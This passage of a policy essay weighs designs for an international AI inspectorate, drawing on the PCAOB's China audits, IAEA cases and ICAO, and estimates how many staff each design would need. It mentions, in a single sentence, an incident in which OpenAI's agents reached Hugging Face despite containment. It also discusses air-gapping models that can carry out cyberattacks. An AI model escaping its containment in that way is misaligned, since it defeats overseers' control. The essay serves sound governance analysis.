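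The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 that let the PCAOB choose the firms and audits, see complete working papers and interview staff. Some information, such as personal data, was for viewing only. More than 30 PCAOB staff then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November, examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. If 30 people worked five days a week, this took about 1,350 person-days, or nearly 170 per audit.

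On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access. The inspection reports, published in May 2023, identified serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. The auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions, though this did not mean the companies' accounts were false. The PCAOB said that high deficiency rates were common in a first inspection. In November 2023 it fined three Chinese audit firms a total of $7.9 million, mostly over cheating on internal training tests at two PwC firms.

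The threat worked because Chinese companies valued American investors and the law left officials little choice about carrying it out. The PCAOB's technical judgement of its own access determined whether the law's countdown ran. Its staff also had to know what complete access looked like. Otherwise, China could have offered a supervised tour and claimed to have complied.

China still protected some of its secrets. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The market sanction gave the PCAOB access to the companies that stayed, but no power over companies that could do without a US listing.

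### Does power matter more than skill?

One conclusion from these cases is that technical capacity matters less than power. Wasil argues that enforcement often depends on what individual states, especially the superpowers, want. Rost argues that the nuclear safeguards system often identifies violations without correcting them. The cases support both. Sound findings led to sanctions on Iran when Russia and China agreed and to very little when they did not. Findings of compliance have not restrained powerful states either. The United States left the Iran deal despite the IAEA's favourable reports, and invaded Iraq in 2003 while UNMOVIC was finding no active weapons programme.

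The opposing conclusion is that a trusted finding makes action possible. Suppose an undecided government thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is cheating, and won't support sanctions unless it is 80% sure. If a rival power would accuse 90% of cheats but also 60% of innocent states, its accusation should raise the government's estimate only to 60%. An accusation from an inspectorate that exposes 70% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of innocent states would raise the estimate from 50% to 93%. The inspectorate could therefore persuade the government to support sanctions when the rival could not, even though it misses more cheats.

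This could help explain why the votes on North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006 were so lopsided. Many Board members had little reason to accept American intelligence by itself, particularly after its errors about Iraqi weapons. But the votes alone don't show why members cast them, and some governments may have voted with an ally regardless of what the inspectors found.

An inspectorate also clears states that have done nothing wrong. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had drawn safeguards conclusions for 179 states the previous year. A clean finding gives a state's neighbours less reason to start their own weapons programmes, but its reliability depends on how good the inspectors are. Iraq had a clean record before 1991 despite running a secret nuclear weapons programme.

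Like the failures described earlier, these cases are famous, so they probably make power look more important than it is. In 1993 the IAEA said that errors in states' declarations were common and that closer investigation usually resolved them. It settled some of North Korea's smaller discrepancies this way. A skilled body may correct hundreds of mistakes that never reach its board, and it needs little political backing to do so.

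When a violation is deliberate, the evidence suggests that power, more than the technical finding, decides whether governments act. None of the three governments gave up what it was hiding simply because inspectors had caught it. But each case also needed technical work that no great power could easily have replaced, whether to expose the lie, monitor the bargain or destroy the weapons. The inspectors' work also affected how many governments joined in and what they could ask for.

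### When a company's home state objects

Unlike the IAEA, an inspectorate that catches an AI company breaking the rules does not need the Security Council, because any government with a large market can penalise the company under its own laws, as the EU can with fines. The company also usually wants to keep its foreign customers, whom rivals can take if it leaves the market.

However, a company can't always comply, because it must obey its own government. The threat fell on companies, but the Chinese auditors could not hand over their papers until the Chinese government let them, which it did because it cared about the companies' access to capital. The effect of a market sanction against an AI developer would likewise depend on how much its home state minded the lost sales. If that state saw a model mainly as a military or intelligence asset, it might accept the loss.

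The home state can also retaliate against the government that asked for the inspection by imposing tariffs, restricting chip exports or withholding models. Europe, which relies on American technology, would find it harder to threaten American developers than the United States did to threaten Chinese companies. Several governments could share this risk by agreeing to close their markets together, and they would be more likely to agree if they all trusted the finding.

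The Security Council would be an especially poor last resort. Iran and Syria needed a permanent member to protect them, but the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, have their own vetoes. An agreement that left penalties to the Council would therefore let the two most important parties block any penalty against their own companies.

Governments could reduce this problem by settling the consequences before anyone is accused. An agreement could require each home state to let its companies admit inspectors, and allow the other parties to close their markets to a company if access had not been restored within, say, 60 days. The home state could still refuse, but it would be breaking its own promise and would know the penalty in advance. Closing markets would do little, however, about a model that a developer kept for internal use or for its own government.

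## Which designs have been proposed, and could they be staffed?

An agreement that fixed its penalties in advance would still need a body to determine whether a party had broken it. Researchers have proposed several designs for such a body since 2023, and some have written draft treaties. Heads of government began asking for one in autumn 2026, in much vaguer terms.

### What leaders and scientists asked for in autumn 2026

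On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the UN in New York (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory tests before release and admit independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

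The first list of signatories had 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). The list therefore lacked the home countries of most leading developers and the country with the largest testing institute.

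Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the text falls well short of that model. It gives no staff numbers, budget or thresholds, and calls only for evaluators to have "sufficient access". A body could "enable verification" by employing inspectors, or just by publishing a manual for national inspectors. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General endorsed the idea the same day.

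About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on 13 October for an international body to set containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. The scientists want developers to begin by "air-gapping" these models, which means running them on machines with no connection to outside networks. The article mentions independent oversight but no staff, budget or right of entry.

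A body this narrow would be fairly easy to staff. Suppose four inspectors visited each of 20 developers and testing laboratories four times a year, for five days at a time. That is 1,600 person-days a year, which 16 inspectors could cover if each spent 100 days in the field. If the body also received 500 incident reports a year and spent three days checking each one, it would need about eight analysts. Doubling the total to allow for support staff gives about 50 people. Most of the inspectors could be network-security specialists, who are much more common than people who can draw out a frontier model's full ability.

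### A treaty inspectorate

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks). An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

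The MIRI draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. They would then update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

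Article III of one proposed agreement would create an Executive Council and a technical body below it. The council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and pay the regular budget. The technical body would have seven divisions to track chips, monitor their use and control research. Its director could change the agreement's limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The article doesn't specify a budget or the number of staff.

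An approved run could not begin until inspectors representing the United States and China were at the site and had agreed in writing. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could later order a pause. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and the coalition could escalate to disrupting their projects.

However, the council decides by consensus and Article III makes it responsible for approving challenge inspections, so on that wording either government could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both governments keep their own inspectors and intelligence work, as the Americans and Soviets did under their missile treaties.

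The approval rule alone would need a large staff, because a run of 10²² operations is small by current standards. It would cost less than $20,000, assuming chips that work at 40% of peak speed and cost $2.50 an hour. If developers began 5,000 such runs a year and each took two inspectors two days, inspections would take 20,000 person-days a year. That would require 200 inspectors, half American and half Chinese, each spending 100 days a year in the field. They would have to understand the code well enough to recognise a forbidden training method.

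The draft also restricts research, since better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in just over four years. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on them partly through interviews. If two interviewers spent half a day a year with each of 10,000 researchers, the interviews would occupy 50 people full time.

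The total rises to about 440 with the 192 staff who would inspect 200 data centres in the earlier worked example. But Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips at first. If that meant one post staffed day and night at each site, the inspections would take about 1,100 people instead of 192, and the total would be about 1,350.

Hiring inspectors in time might be harder than hiring enough of them. If inspectors spent half their working days in the field, about 56 of them, working in teams of four, could make one three-day visit to each of 200 large sites in 120 days. If there were also 20,000 small clusters, and two inspectors spent a day at each, more than 900 additional inspectors would be needed. The technical body could not recruit and train that many people in four months, so the two governments would have to supply most of them. The draft also lets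 the technical body order states to concentrate their chips in fewer places, which would reduce the inspection work later.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying more on controls that prevent violations, such as chips that cannot exceed a licensed amount of computing. It compares these chips to employers withholding income tax from wages, and inspections to tax audits. The chips would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but they are not ready.

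The new organisation that Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose would need fewer inspectors than the MIRI draft. It would rely more on monitoring than on visits. A global network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, and would visit others when a state asked or the data looked unusual. Some anomalies would trigger a visit automatically.

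The earlier estimates suggest a staff of roughly 150, not counting model evaluators. Four visits a year to the 50 largest sites would take 48 staff. Handling false alarms, at 5% of monthly readings from 200 sites, would take about 29 more, including support, and checking the software's mistakes could occupy 75 analysts.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave staffing, the trigger settings and the terms of access for later work. They point out that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. The proposed organisation could start analysing trade data before a treaty existed, but it could not enter buildings at that stage.

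### Certifying regulators instead of companies

An international body could check national regulators and leave them to check the companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify a country if its laws met agreed standards and its regulator could enforce them. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The organization would not cover military AI.

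Certified countries would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, whereas under most treaties governments have to take action to punish a violator. But if one large market left, others could follow in a chain.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. In 2015 it publicly flagged Thailand's regulator, which had too few qualified inspectors, as a safety concern. ICAO's auditors had no power to ground aircraft, but other governments acted on their finding. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand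 created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

The central staff could be small. If six auditors spent 30 working days on each of 50 countries every three years, the work would take about 15 full-time people, or 30 with support staff. But national regulators would still need people to test models and inspect data centres. If 20 regulators each hired ten specialists, they would need 200 in total, and would compete with one another and with AI companies to recruit them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation offer to monitor firms for countries that can't do so themselves.

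Auditing national regulators would protect companies' secrets better than a foreign inspectorate would, because developers would deal mainly with their own government. But a regulator could pass its audit and still overlook a violation by a company its government favours. The auditors would also visit too rarely to notice a single training run. ICAO has 193 member states, and its safety audit programme carried out 97 activities from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, reaching every member once would take about six years, and some of the activities were only written requests or remote checks.

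Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit and negotiate the standards separately. A shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could begin and use trade to attract the rest.

### Pooling the national institutes

Governments could also build on the network of testing institutes they already have. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) argues that only networked and distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI development. He recommends expanding what exists instead of consolidating it in one body, and giving poorer countries more say in technical standards.

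If each of the network's ten founding members lent three evaluators, the network would have the 30-person team from the earlier worked example. The loss would be minor for Britain's AISI, but South Korea's much smaller institute would lose about a tenth of its planned staff. Each government would keep paying its own people, so the network would need only a small budget for travel and computing.

The network's evaluators could start almost immediately, but they could test only models that companies chose to share or that one member could demand under its own law. Because China was not a founding member, the network's results would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

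### Canada's technology stability board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told Bloomberg in September that a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

The G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen economies, including the United States and China. The FSB monitors risks and agrees common standards by consensus, but it cannot force members to adopt them. Its secretariat has only a few dozen people, many on loan from members. It works in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, which pays most of its costs.

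The FSB needs only a small staff because its members do most of the work. Each year, for example, the FSB publishes a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. National regulators, who employ thousands of bank examiners, then require those banks to hold more capital. Members also review one another's progress and publish the results. Few countries have AI examiners or an AI regulator with legal powers, so an AI board as small as the FSB would have little national expertise to coordinate.

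Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a more ambitious board on 22 September, one that would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, does not examine banks itself. If the AI board tested 30 models a year with its own staff, it would need about 50 evaluators and test builders, plus a secretariat of perhaps 40. If members ran the tests instead, the board would depend on the same voluntary access as the existing network.

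On 3 December Solomon said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". Global News reports that he did not directly answer whether governments had agreed to create the board, saying only that Canada was working with its allies. He gave no staffing or funding figures and no terms of access.

### Objections and replies

The US government rejects international control of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). But later that week his government agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, so it accepts some cooperation with a rival when it negotiates the terms itself.

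An inspectorate would have little to inspect if the United States did not join. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data that put about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in the United States and about 15% in China. Certification could begin without the United States, but if the founding members made trade bans compulsory, they would have to shut out most of the best models. A voluntary incident registry or a set of shared tests would lose much less from a US absence.

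Some critics fear regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Dario Amodei's request to relax US competition law so that companies could work together on safety. He said a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them". France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that calls to slow down came from those in the lead and would keep them there.

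Companies could capture an international body that sets AI standards. Two of the 12 people who wrote *International Governance of Civilian AI* worked at Microsoft, though this does not show that the company influenced the design. The paper proposes giving board seats to technical experts, civil society and countries without frontier companies. That would limit companies' voting power, but they could still capture the board if only they understood the tests. A body with its own skilled evaluators could reject a standard that burdened small firms without making models safer. Computing thresholds also exempt most small developers.

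Others think existing law is enough. Four days before the scientists' letter, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told Reuters that the AI Act could deal with the risks from rogue systems. But the AI Office has only a small safety unit and no authority over foreign governments. Countries outside the EU would also have to rely on whatever information the EU chose to share.

Better engineering might have prevented some of the summer's incidents without any new institution. An air gap, for example, might have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face. But skilled people can neglect precautions they know about, as AISI's own incident that month showed, which is a good reason to have someone else check. The scientists who signed the October letter want both better engineering and oversight.

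Gomes objects that limiting access to AI models can push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised foreign providers. In 2025 US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. At the price in the MIRI draft, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for one of the sites that Scher and Thiergart warned could be used together for a secret training run. Gomes also cites research in which training a model on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, weakened its safeguards. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit would not notice this. Gomes still favours an international body like the IAEA, but wants it to check that chips are running approved safeguards while models remain widely available.

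The MIRI draft could also strengthen authoritarian governments, since it would centralise chips and have officials keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that superintelligence could give one to ten people far more power, and that several governments could supervise the inspectors. This reply will mainly persuade people who share their forecast. The objection is weaker against the scientists' proposal, under which inspectors would examine test networks and incident reports.

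Finally, treaties take years to negotiate and bring into force. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force. Bodies without a treaty can start much sooner. The FSB held its first meeting within three months of the G20's decision. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, in July 1989, and the task force issued its first 40 recommendations the following April. But these bodies cannot send inspectors into a country that refuses them.

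Governments can shorten the wait for inspectors by preparing before a treaty takes effect. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, before the Senate had approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It drew heavily on the armed forces for staff. The treaty took effect on 1 June, and American inspectors were working in the Soviet Union a month later.

### The designs compared

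The staff numbers are the rough estimates given above, and the last column includes judgements about what each body could do first.

| Design | What it checks | Whose staff | Right of access | Consequence | Who pays | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Chips, training runs and research | Its own, plus US and Chinese inspectors: 440 to 1,350 | Physical access to declared sites | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Council members | 120 days after taking effect, if governments lend inspectors |
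| Uppsala inspectorate | Computing power and how operators use it | Its own: about 150 | Remote data, then visits, some triggered automatically | Left open | Left open | Trade data at once, visits after a treaty |
| Certification | National laws and regulators | About 30 auditors and support staff, plus perhaps 200 national specialists | Through national law | Loss of markets and chip supplies | Founding states | Structure within six months of a summit, audits later |
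| Network of institutes | Models that members can obtain | About 30 on loan | Mostly voluntary | None | Each member | Almost at once |
| Technology stability board | Models before release, according to Solomon | A secretariat of about 40, plus 50 if it tests models itself | Not stated | Peer pressure, if it copies the FSB | Not stated | Months after governments agree |
| Scientists' proposed body | Containment and incidents | About 50 | "Independent oversight", with no details | Not stated | Not stated | A voluntary registry within months, visits later |

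### A possible order of construction

Governments don't have to choose one design at the start. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. The order below would build technical capacity first, so inspectors would be ready if governments later agreed to admit them.

To share tests, the institutes would agree on what counts as an incident, how to score cheating and what each report must state. They would also prepare practice cases with known answers, such as a model with a planted ability or a server list with false entries. This requires no treaty or access to secret models. Chinese institutes should take part from the beginning, because China would have little reason to accept tests its rivals designed without it.

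People on a roster could train together for a month each year. Without common methods, two members of the same team might test the same model differently and argue over the result. Practice cases would show which candidates could find what was hidden, so governments could choose people by skill as well as nationality. Training 100 people would take 2,000 person-days a year, equal to ten full-time posts. Volunteer companies could host mock inspections, much as Jordan hosted the test-ban organisation's field exercise.

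The roster needs a secretariat to keep its records, maintain its tools and call people up. A staff of 40 to 50 could do this and also run the incident registry. The secretariat could use the mock inspections to measure how long a visit takes and how often inspectors raise false alarms, and then use those figures to plan a larger body. Members should pay compulsory dues, since a secretariat that relied on donations could lose its best people in a year when donations fell.

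**Inspection rights.** Before admitting inspectors to real facilities, governments would want evidence that the inspectors could find violations, avoid false accusations and keep secrets. The secretariat's record would provide some of that evidence. Negotiators could then base the access rules on methods that had worked in trials, and settle the penalties at the same time. This stage does need binding law, and the United States and China would both have to accept it before anyone could verify a worldwide compute limit.

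The process could stall before the last stage, as it has at the test-ban organisation. A serious incident could speed it up, as the 1991 Gulf War did for inspections in Iraq. An AI body that already had a trained roster and a draft text would not have to borrow and train people in a hurry, as the UN did for Iraq.
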